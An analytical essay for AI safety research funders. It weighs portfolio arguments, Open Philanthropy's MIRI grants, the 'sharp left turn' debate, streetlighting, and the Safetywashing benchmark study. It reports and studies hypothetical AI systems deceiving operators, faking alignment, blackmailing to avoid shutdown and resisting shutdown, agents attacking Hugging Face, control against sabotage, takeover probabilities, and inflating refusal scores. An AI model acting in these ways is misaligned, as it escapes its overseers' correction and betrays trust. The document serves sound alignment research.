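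Researchers who move from one claim to the other may be doing so in good faith. Many disagree with their critics about whether a technique has flaws that will show up only in very powerful systems. If they think it has no such flaws, the two claims are close to equivalent for them. But a reviewer still needs to know which claim the proposal depends on.

There are several good accounts of how a limited technique could matter:

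- People may only need to align systems slightly more capable than themselves, if those systems can then take over the alignment research.
- The technique may become an ingredient in a better method, as interpretability tools might for almost any scheme that requires someone to look inside a model.
- Researchers may learn practical lessons that carry over, which is how Anthropic defended training on human feedback as safety research.
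- The technique may turn out to work on powerful systems after all, because the concepts those systems learn happen to be ones that people can understand.

Each account makes the project depend on something different, so each is open to a different objection. The first fails if capabilities jump too quickly for a handover. The second fails if the better method turns out not to need the ingredient. The last is a hope about the world that may be impossible to test before the system is built. An applicant who says only that the work is useful avoids all these objections by not choosing among the accounts.

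Even a good account leaves a question about priorities. A critic can accept that a project will make progress on a technique everyone agrees is insufficient, and still ask whether the same people would achieve more by improving the field's ability to find better techniques. The Anthropic employee partly answered this by proposing to start with the simplest methods and work up to harder scenarios. That approach can handle at least the easier scenarios, but critics doubt that it extends to those where simple methods seem to work and then abruptly fail.

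Buck Shlegeris (2023), in *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, showed how a researcher can call work useful without implying that it is enough. His talk described his favourite current plan for aligning very powerful AI and the research priorities that followed from it. In a note above the talk, he regretted having sounded too relaxed about the risks. He thought there would be something like a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover if laboratories followed this kind of plan and deployed such systems within ten years. This is a personal guess, but a funder can see from it that research serving the plan could succeed and still leave an enormous risk.

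Reviewers can get a similar statement from applicants by asking what the work is useful for and what would still be missing if it fully succeeded.

### What would count as evidence of shielding

These texts show that people in the field reason in terms of portfolios, and that some critics suspect them of avoiding objections that way. They don't show that a weak agenda kept its funding as a result. They also aren't evidence of bad faith, because a researcher who sincerely believes in a broad portfolio would use the same words as one who wanted to avoid a question.

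The word "portfolio" is a particularly poor sign that an institution is lenient about individual projects, because it can value a range of grants and still judge each one strictly. The UK AI Security Institute called the projects in its Alignment Project a portfolio, yet it turned down most of the applications.

To show that a portfolio argument protected an agenda, an investigator would need the record of an actual decision. Someone must have raised a specific criticism before the decision, and the applicant or funder must have replied with a portfolio argument and never answered the criticism. The investigator would also need some reason to think the agenda would otherwise have received less money. This condition is the hardest to meet, because funders usually have several reasons for a grant and rarely publish how much each one mattered.

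A funder could get around the difficulty with an experiment. It could send the same proposal and the same unanswered objection to two groups of reviewers chosen at random, and add a paragraph about the value of funding many different approaches to one group's copy. If that group gave higher scores, the paragraph would have raised them despite the objection, as critics suspect. The funder could also check its past files to see whether it renewed grants with unanswered objections more often when the file included an appeal to variety, though those grants might differ from the rest in other ways.

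### The grants to MIRI

One series of grants has enough public documentation to come close to a test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit whose main programme at the time, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Its researchers asked, for example, how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it can't feasibly verify.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with the help of four technical advisers and eight outside academics. One of its own staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a notable exception. They compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had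 made limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had "little potential" to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless recommended a grant of $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest to date. One reason was "intellectual diversity". Open Philanthropy explained that MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard safety measures, which might make it especially good at understanding how they could go wrong. Unlike the evasive kind of portfolio argument, this one names a specific contribution that a critic could dispute and that would not apply to just any unpopular agenda.

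Because of its reservations, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI expand as fast as it could. It published the unfavourable findings and said that renewal after two years would probably require a stronger case for the research, impressive results from a newer agenda on machine learning, or some other new benefit. This was not shielding by the definition used here, since the funder raised the criticism itself and let it reduce the grant. The effect of the appeal to diversity also can't be isolated, because Open Philanthropy had other reasons for the grant. It doubted its own assessment, wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, and thought the organisation deserved something for the staff time the review had taken.

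The increase a year later is harder to judge. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate, although its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. The main new evidence was an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of one MIRI result. Open Philanthropy thought this strengthened the case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety research.

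One enthusiastic expert is relevant evidence, because it had earlier been hard to find anyone qualified who was enthusiastic. But the expert's review seems to address the technical quality of the work more than the objection that even good work of this kind would do little to reduce risk. To that extent, the agenda's difference from other research helped to support a larger grant while an important criticism remained unanswered. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this, and it is a defensible way to treat a long shot.

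The funder gave a second reason for the increase. In 2016 it had worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, but that worry faded after it made several more grants in the field. The larger portfolio made it easier to give more to a disputed agenda without any change in the agenda. This is a sensible point about how outsiders would read the grant, but it doesn't answer the criticism.

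Open Philanthropy's public reasons then became much less detailed. When it recommended another $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020, it explained that it saw the basic pros and cons much as in its past write-ups and that a committee's aggregated judgements had set the amount. It gave the same explanation that year for a grant of about $1.6 million to Ought, which had a quite different agenda. According to MIRI (2020), the new money and the remainder of a 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. That is nearly nine times the annual sum of 2016. An outsider can't tell from Open Philanthropy's explanation whether the committee's members thought the original objection had been answered, thought other benefits outweighed it, or had stopped discussing it.

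Later events don't settle the matter either. MIRI (2024) wrote that the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, a judgement that also covers the agendas Open Philanthropy's advisers had preferred. A funder who backs research at long odds should expect most of it to fail, so even a clear failure of Agent Foundations would be only weak evidence that the grants were a mistake.

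## The charge that funded agendas avoid the hard problem, and the replies

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's research would do much to reduce risk. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had the same doubt about nearly all other alignment research. He described a difficulty that he expected would make alignment efforts fail, reviewed the field's main proposals, and concluded that hardly any addressed it. If he was right, a funder could support all of those proposals and still have almost no protection against the danger he expected.

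### The difficulty Soares named

According to Soares in *A central AI alignment problem*, the central difficulty is that an AI system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment does. A skill or habit generalises if it carries over to situations that training did not cover. Soares expects that at some point a system will become good at subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

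His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and they evolved hunger and a desire for sex as a result. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying food. They also learned to build rockets, although selection had never favoured that ability.

Soares explains the asymmetry by arguing that a system learns the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well from many different tasks, because those lessons work everywhere, as arithmetic does. Improvement on almost any task therefore pushes the system towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers wanted, since competence is useful for any goal. A competent system with other goals also has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, because it can't pursue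 those goals once it is off.

He imagines a developer called OpenMind whose systems follow instructions in video games, let designated characters remove them from play, and answer moral questions well. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities increase sharply, its training to accept shutdown fails, and it starts to deceive its operators when that is useful.

If this is right, good behaviour in current models is weak evidence, because Soares expects it to continue until the leap. He raised the objection that nothing could then count against his view. He replied that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say which thresholds. A funder should not accept such a vague failure condition from either an applicant or a critic.

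Soares did not think the problem was extraordinarily hard, and compared it to other scientific fields that people have mastered. He was pessimistic because so few people were trying to solve it.

### Testing plans against it

In a follow-up that July, Soares asked whether each plan would deal with this difficulty if it achieved its aims. Two of his verdicts show how this differs from asking whether the plan is likely to succeed.

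One concerns eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Researchers would train a second system, a reporter, to reveal what the main system knows but doesn't mention. If the main system began to contemplate deception, the reporter would expose it and developers could train the behaviour away. Soares set aside whether anyone could build such a reporter and asked how it would fare in a sharp left turn. He saw three problems:

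- The main system might gain its new abilities from something other than training, much as people owe their technology more to culture than to genes. Developers might then be unable to correct it quickly with more training.
- Its concepts might change so fast that the reporter could no longer interpret them.
- A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would need some way to keep it honest through the same leap.

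He concluded that the plan works only if most new abilities come gradually from training, which is exactly what he doubts.

Soares judged John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions more favorably. It rests on the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at similar ones. If that is true, people might learn to identify the concepts inside an unfamiliar AI system and choose which ones it pursues. Soares doubted the hypothesis and didn't expect the research to succeed, but he still counted it as an attempt to solve the central difficulty because success would solve a large part of it.

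He accepted a form of the portfolio argument. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas like natural abstractions, he wrote, he would start to think the odds might be favourable. This reasoning is arithmetically sound, since a hundred independent agendas with a 1 per cent chance each would give a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. But he objected that most existing agendas would not belong among the hundred.

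The weakness of Soares's method is that most of his verdicts are dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers. He acknowledged this, and that he had checked only a few of them with the people concerned. One reader objected that a critic ought to quote what researchers have published. The objection matters in at least one case, where Soares faulted a proposal for failing at something its proponents had not claimed it would do. He dismissed the proposal, which was to train truthful AI systems, because it presupposed a solution to the hard part. A contributor replied that they had never offered it as a plan for the central problems, and that they had written in their paper that work on truthfulness would run into many of the same difficulties.

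He also had no count to support his impression that most of the field, weighted by hours worked, was not trying to solve the problem. Arb Research's tally of 29 agendas that would help with wrongly generalised goals doesn't refute it, because an agenda can help with that danger without helping to keep a system aligned through a sudden leap in ability. The tally also gives an agenda with three researchers the same weight as one with a hundred.

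### Why such work might persist

Two years later, Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, tried to explain why researchers keep doing the kind of work Soares had criticised. He called it streetlighting, after the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth assumed that the field is streetlighting rather than arguing for it. He said that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages, and referred readers to his own earlier posts and to Soares's review. A reviewer who cites him as evidence that funded agendas avoid the hard problem is therefore citing his premise. He was also not a neutral observer, since his own agenda was one of the few Soares had approved of.

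His main explanation is a selection model with two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is making no headway, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces small but tangible results. He and his funders feel that he is making progress, and the funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see even though it is hard to measure whether they make a catastrophe less likely.

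This process doesn't require bad judgement or bad faith. Suppose that 50 newcomers start on hard questions and 50 on easy ones, and that each year half of those on hard questions and a tenth of those on easy ones leave. After three years, about six remain on hard questions and 36 on easy ones, so about 85 per cent of those who remain work on easy questions.

Wentworth noted that the easy work could still be the right work. Under the model, an agenda's survival is poor evidence of its value when funders reward visible output. A funder that wants variety but renews whatever produces results may therefore end up with less variety than it started with. Longer grants for people like Alice might not fix this, because in the story she is right that she is getting nowhere.

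Wentworth extends the model to companies by imagining a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two respected thinkers and adopts the views of the one who leaves some room for racing. This is a plausible account of how a convenient theory could spread, but Wentworth offers no evidence about how any real company chose its strategy.

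He also proposes a "flinching away" model, about what happens in a researcher's mind. Carol starts work on ELK and notices that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, so nobody could learn from it or train it away. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. Only then does she find a justification. She might say that:

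- the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption;
- an easier version will make useful marginal progress;
- her work is for near-term AI systems, which may then solve the harder problems.

Most often, according to Wentworth, she simply doesn't think about the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Any of the three justifications could also be a sound reason. Wentworth thought the details mattered little, since a person who is flinching will always find another excuse. But this makes the flinching model almost impossible to test, because any defence of an agenda can count as an excuse. The selection model is easier to test, because a funder could follow newcomers from their first topic and compare how long those on hard and easy questions kept their funding.

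The only evidence so far is anecdotal, and it conflicts. One person who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety thought that the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. Another thought that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good as an approach to the big problem. A third, who shares Wentworth's worries, found researchers willing to discuss whether their work would matter, and even to change direction, when a critic had read the paper and engaged with its details. If that experience is typical, critics may have mistaken resistance to vague criticism for flinching from the hard problem.

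### Is the difficulty clear enough to guide research?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which developed ELK, replied to Soares that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. He wanted to know what the system would be computing, why that computation would keep working in new situations, and why a particular alignment method would fail there. He argued that researchers should instead work on the hardest difficulty they can state concretely, and expect other difficulties to appear later.

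He described how ARC does this. Its researchers write down ways an AI system might become capable far outside its training. It might have a causal model of the world that stays accurate in new situations, follow longer chains of deduction, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. The researchers then ask whether a proposed alignment method would keep up in each case, and add every gap to a list of problems.

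Christiano had also considered Soares's point that new abilities might not come from training. For example, a model might run its own internal search for strategies that work well. Christiano thought this was a real problem but not a fatal one, since aligning an internal search looked much like aligning the training process. He also did not believe that the sharp left turn summed up a pattern of past failures, because existing alignment methods fail for more basic reasons.

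The counter-argument is that the hard part may be turning a vague worry into a concrete problem that still captures it, so researchers who work only on what they can already describe might never reach it. But waiting for clarity about the central difficulty is also risky, since people could try indefinitely to pin down a difficulty that doesn't exist.

One advantage of Christiano's rule for funders is that applicants can follow it without sharing Soares's view of the future. They have to name a difficulty and describe a case where it would make existing methods fail. The hypothetical applicant with the cleaner human ratings would fail this test as clearly as they would fail Soares's.

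Other researchers doubt that the difficulty is real. Some reject the evolutionary analogy because evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, by shaping how brains learn and what they find rewarding, and each person's goals then developed through experience. They think training an AI system is more like a person learning over a lifetime. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, also presents the argument that alignment generalises further than capabilities, the opposite of Soares's claim. Its author traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side expects AI systems to have, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

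One of the researchers whose views Soares had caricatured gave his scenario a probability of perhaps 20 per cent. Another thought it unlikely and was deliberately working on the situations they did expect. Considering a scenario unlikely is a legitimate reason to leave a difficulty out. Unlike someone using the portfolio argument as a shield, a researcher who gives this reason is making a claim about the world that a reviewer can dispute.

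### Indirect progress and easier problems

Some critics of Wentworth agree that much alignment research is streetlighting but accuse him of a nirvana fallacy, meaning that he rejects useful work because it falls short of an ideal. They argue that progress on a hard problem can come from work that doesn't seem to address it, as happened with neural networks. For years, some specialists in language and vision insisted that these networks learned only surface patterns and were making no progress towards real understanding. The specialists were right that the networks struggled with basic reasoning. But larger versions of the same networks became today's language models, and the approaches that aimed more directly at understanding have not done better.

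This reply shows that an agenda isn't necessarily worthless just because it doesn't tackle the central difficulty directly. It doesn't show that any particular agenda is worthwhile, since the proponents of every failed approach could have said the same. The comparison is also limited because researchers could see language models getting better at language, whereas a method meant to prevent hidden misalignment may appear to work when it doesn't. It would be more discriminating to ask whether a technique is a first step that could scale up to the full problem or a trick that people will drop once they find the real solution, as the comparison's own proponent suggested for interpretability.

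In the annual review where users of the forum LessWrong reassess older posts, another reviewer gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of −4 and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems. If solving problem A would reduce risk ten times as much as solving problem B, but a researcher is a hundred times more likely to solve B, then working on B is worth ten times as much.

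That reasoning is sound if solving B reduces risk by itself. But if A and B are parts of one plan and everyone in the field reasons this way, the field may leave A untouched. A researcher also has to estimate how much B matters, and can't infer that from how easy B is. One critic of the field accepted that collective streetlighting is a reasonable way to do science when nobody yet understands the problem well. The critic thought the alignment researchers of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems that way, but would take far longer than the time available.

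The same reviewer said that Wentworth had got several facts wrong, including the technical background of participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Wentworth had mainly blamed the field's condition on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thought these clubs brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, while the core problems required roughly the ability of a physics postdoc. Neither he nor the reviewer gave figures. The selection model doesn't depend on who is right, because the selection it describes would push talented newcomers towards easy questions too.

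A second reviewer gave the post +4 and found the "flinching away" model insightful, but questioned whether alignment research should always aim at solving a given problem. The reviewer thought that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, and that the field might do better to aim for deep scientific understanding.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Since these exchanges, AI models have become much more capable and, by most measures, better behaved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that this has persuaded some researchers that the worst is over. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, whose list of difficulties Arb Research used for its tally, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per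 cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment makes no further progress.

Garriga-Alonso disputes the suddenness of the sharp left turn. He thinks that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. Developers can therefore fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. If he is right, the imperfect generalisation of alignment matters much less, since people can correct it along the way.

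Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is optimistic for a different reason. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that the company's models became substantially more aligned during 2025 according to automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. In those tests, simple training also practically eliminated behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

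Leike still says that the hard problem of aligning systems whose actions people can no longer understand is unsolved. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on the related question of how to supervise difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Leike hopes that people won't have to solve the hard problem themselves, but can build an AI researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still check, and let it solve the rest.

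His colleague Evan Hubinger supports that plan but doesn't think it excuses human researchers from working on the hard problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) argues that making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of them, and that a developer in a race may not have time to leave them all until the end. He considers current models fairly well aligned but says that experience with them hasn't yet tested the main reasons to expect trouble.

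Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward a system for gathering resources and influence. With enough of this training, it might become a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own and pretend to be aligned to protect them. Training would then no longer correct those goals, because the system would already be behaving as its trainers wanted. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 per cent. In 2025 he wrote that it was still the most concerning possibility, and that developers had not really encountered it yet because they had done little training of that kind.

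Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is closer to Soares. In *An Alien Mind*, he calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems will face situations increasingly unlike their training. He cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents respected the boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. That their good behaviour carried over only in part is some evidence for Soares's general worry, but not for a sharp left turn, in which capability suddenly leaps and leaves alignment behind. Pachocki describes a gradual race between the two, and thinks no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

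*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also describes a race. Its author thinks alignment is improving as models become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

The improvement in behaviour is consistent with both camps' views. In 2022 Soares predicted that systems would do better on alignment tests before the sharp left turn and that this would create false confidence. But better results are also what one would expect if alignment were fairly easy. Smooth progress is more of a problem for Soares, because he said he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds without a leap. However, he never said where the thresholds were, so nobody can tell whether models have passed them.

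### Asking which difficulty an agenda addresses

Leike, Hubinger and Soares each describe the hard problem differently, but a critic can ask which difficulty an agenda addresses, and how, without first proving which of them is right. The applicant can choose which difficulty to name, and can reject Soares's. The answers fall into three groups.

| Route | What the applicant states | Example | What a reviewer can press on |
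|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Every main step from the research to a solution of a named difficulty | Leike's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher that then works out how to align superintelligence | Whether people can trust the AI researcher before anyone has solved the hard problem |
| Partial, dependent on named others | What the research contributes and which other agendas must supply the rest | Control, which makes it harder for a misaligned model to sabotage research | Whether the other agendas can finish in the time that control gains |
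| None stated | That the work is useful, or that the field needs many bets | The invented applicant with cleaner human ratings | Which difficulty the applicant has in mind |

The groups are based on what an applicant has said, and a complete route can still be wrong. Leike's plan includes every main step, but it fails if the automated researcher is subtly unreliable in ways that people can't detect. A modest agenda with a partial route may be a better use of money than an ambitious one whose first step is hopeless.

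Hubinger's account of control is a good example of a partial route because a reviewer can see from it what control is for and what it would leave undone. He calls control a second layer of defence in case researchers don't solve the other problems in time. It would extend the period in which developers can get useful alignment research out of a model they don't fully trust, over at least some range of capabilities. He doesn't claim that it would align the model.

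Research meant as one part of a larger solution also has to produce something the other parts can use. Hubinger recommends work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way so they can check whether a remedy works. He hopes to apply the lessons to future models whose misalignment nobody can check. An applicant who proposes such work should therefore explain why a remedy that works on the artificial case would also work on the real one.

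An applicant who has not stated a route from the agenda to the hard problem may still be able to give one when asked. Or the work may be the curiosity-driven science that Wentworth's second reviewer defended, which a funder can reasonably support for the quality of the people and their questions. But until someone can say which difficulty the work would help with, the funder should not count any difficulty as covered by it.

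## Safetywashing: when safety benchmarks measure general capability

An applicant who can't say which difficulty the work addresses may still be able to show that models trained with the new method score higher on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If bigger models score higher on the same benchmark without the method, some or all of the gain may be unrelated to the agenda. Safetywashing means presenting improvements in general capability as improvements in safety.

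### From an accusation to a measurement

In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) introduced the word to the forum LessWrong by analogy with greenwashing, though one reader remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more money and people, more people would have reasons to make their projects look more useful to alignment than they were. His example was a new company that trained models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Judging only from its website, he guessed that the project did more harm than good.

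A few months later, *Beware safety-washing* applied the term to companies that mislead people about how much they prioritise safety. A company might set up and publicise a safety team but give it little power, or choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the accusation testable by asking whether safety benchmarks distinguish safer models from more capable ones. On the paper's account, people can safetywash without intending to. A company misrepresents its result if it advertises a higher score as safety progress while knowing that the score only reflects a bigger model. A researcher who picks a popular truthfulness test without knowing that its scores rise with capability has made an honest mistake. Both might publish the same graph, so anyone alleging deception would also need evidence of what they knew.

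Ren and colleagues suggest three ways that safetywashing arises. People assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be about safety. Companies want to look responsible. And researchers describe capabilities work (research that makes AI systems better at tasks in general) as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how often any of them occurs.

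### How the study works

The researchers tested 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which haven't had that training. They analysed the two groups separately. The method has four steps:

1. Put the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
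2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Model i's capability score is its weighted total, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

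The result, called the benchmark's capabilities correlation, runs from 100 per cent, when the two rankings are identical, to −100 per cent, when one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

One capability score per model is a reasonable summary only if scores on the twelve benchmarks are strongly correlated, and they were. The first principal component captured 70.8 per cent of the variance among chat models and 78.3 per cent among base models.

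An invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks shows the calculation.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Misuse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | −1.60 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.30 | 45 | 72 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 0.20 | 40 | 48 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.50 | 55 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.20 | 70 | 66 |

Model A scores 1.41 standard deviations below the mean on knowledge and 0.85 below on maths. Because there are only two benchmarks and they are positively correlated, the principal component gives each the same weight, 0.707, so A's capability score is 0.707 × (−1.41 − 0.85), or −1.60. The capability score captures 94 per cent of the variance in the two tests.

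If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

On the truthfulness test, only B and C swap places compared with the capability ranking, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 90 per cent. On the misuse test, the sum is 22 and the correlation is −10 per cent. A developer could expect to raise the truthfulness score, but not the misuse score, just by building a more capable model.

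Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

### What the study found

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The table gives a selection of results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
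|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
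| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated text designed to unlock harmful answers | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

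QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were the study's main tests of alignment with human preferences. People prefer competent assistants, so more capable models unsurprisingly do well on both.

The researchers compared these figures with the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 67.5 per cent. A safety benchmark with a similar figure isn't clearly distinct from a capability benchmark. The researchers counted anything below 40 per cent as low.

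The first yardstick slightly favours the study's argument because it compares one benchmark with another, whereas the safety figures compare a benchmark with the combined capability score. Individual capability benchmarks correlated with that score at 83 per cent on average, ranging from 61.5 to 89.7. MT-Bench is slightly below that average and Chatbot Arena is near the bottom of the range. Both still overlap heavily with capability, but the case against Chatbot Arena is weaker than the case against QuALITY.

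The 40 per cent line is also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70 per cent. Even that range assumes that the models are independent, but eight of them belong to one family, Qwen1.5.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge exam, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1 per cent. The Brier score also penalises a model for being unsure. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one for which both figures are 90 per cent, but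 the first has a penalty of 0.24 and the second 0.09. A developer who moved from the first model to the second and reported the lower penalty as better calibration would be reporting better accuracy.

BBQ, a test of social bias, has a similar problem. Some of its questions leave out the fact needed to answer them, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Others supply the fact, so a model mainly has to read carefully. Scores on these questions had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. BBQ's creators included them as a comparison for the first kind, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have presented the results as evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and don't claim that anyone intended to deceive.

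### What the correlations can't show

A safety gain can be real even if it correlates highly with general capability. If a larger model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off, whether or not anyone was working on safety. The correlation suggests only that scaling would probably have brought the improvement anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow. They also warn that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer overall, because the same progress that reduces its errors makes it more useful for building weapons.

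A high correlation also doesn't show that a particular technique is useless. Suppose a new training method adds ten points to every model's truthfulness score in the invented example. The method works, but the correlation is still 90 per cent because the ranking stays the same. A researcher has to compare the same model with and without the method to detect its effect. Ren and colleagues accept that this comparison controls for capability, but they doubt that researchers would keep to it as a norm, because there is strong pressure to raise a popular score by any available means. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

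The correlations may also arise because developers give newer models, which tend to be more capable, more safety training. A reader raised this possibility in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary of the study. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if neither caused the other. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and called them a practical starting point. The results for base models answer part of this objection. These models haven't had the later safety training, yet their capability scores still had a 64.2 per cent correlation with MT-Bench and a 69.7 per cent correlation with TruthfulQA.

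The advice to leave highly correlated problems to scaling is riskier than it sounds. If Soares is right that test results will improve until a sharp left turn, we would expect to see a high correlation before a disaster. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* concedes in a footnote that a benchmark may fail to capture how a safety property could diverge from capability. The study is also very critical of alignment theory, because intuitive arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability. That criticism of the arguments is fair, but the study doesn't test predictions about systems far more capable than its 26 chat models.

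A low correlation with general capability is even weaker evidence that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. Refusal tests have a subtler version of this problem. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 models. The models that did best on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worst on a test of answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous, with correlations between −67 and −77 per cent. A developer could therefore raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more of everything, which has little to do with capability but doesn't improve safety much either.

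A benchmark is also less useful for safetywashing when models' scores barely differ. If the best and worst models score 50.5 and 50.1, capability could predict their order perfectly, but nobody would have much to advertise. One co-author, speaking only for themselves, made much the same point in reply to another reader's question.

### Newer models and other tests

All the chat models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and none is close to today's best systems. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons. When they added one, GPT-4o, its capability score was clearly higher than all the others. They also expected the correlations to change over time, as had happened with TruthfulQA, which appeared to be less correlated with scale among weaker models.

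The broadest later test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports the general concern. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, but tests of refusal and excessive refusal did not. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

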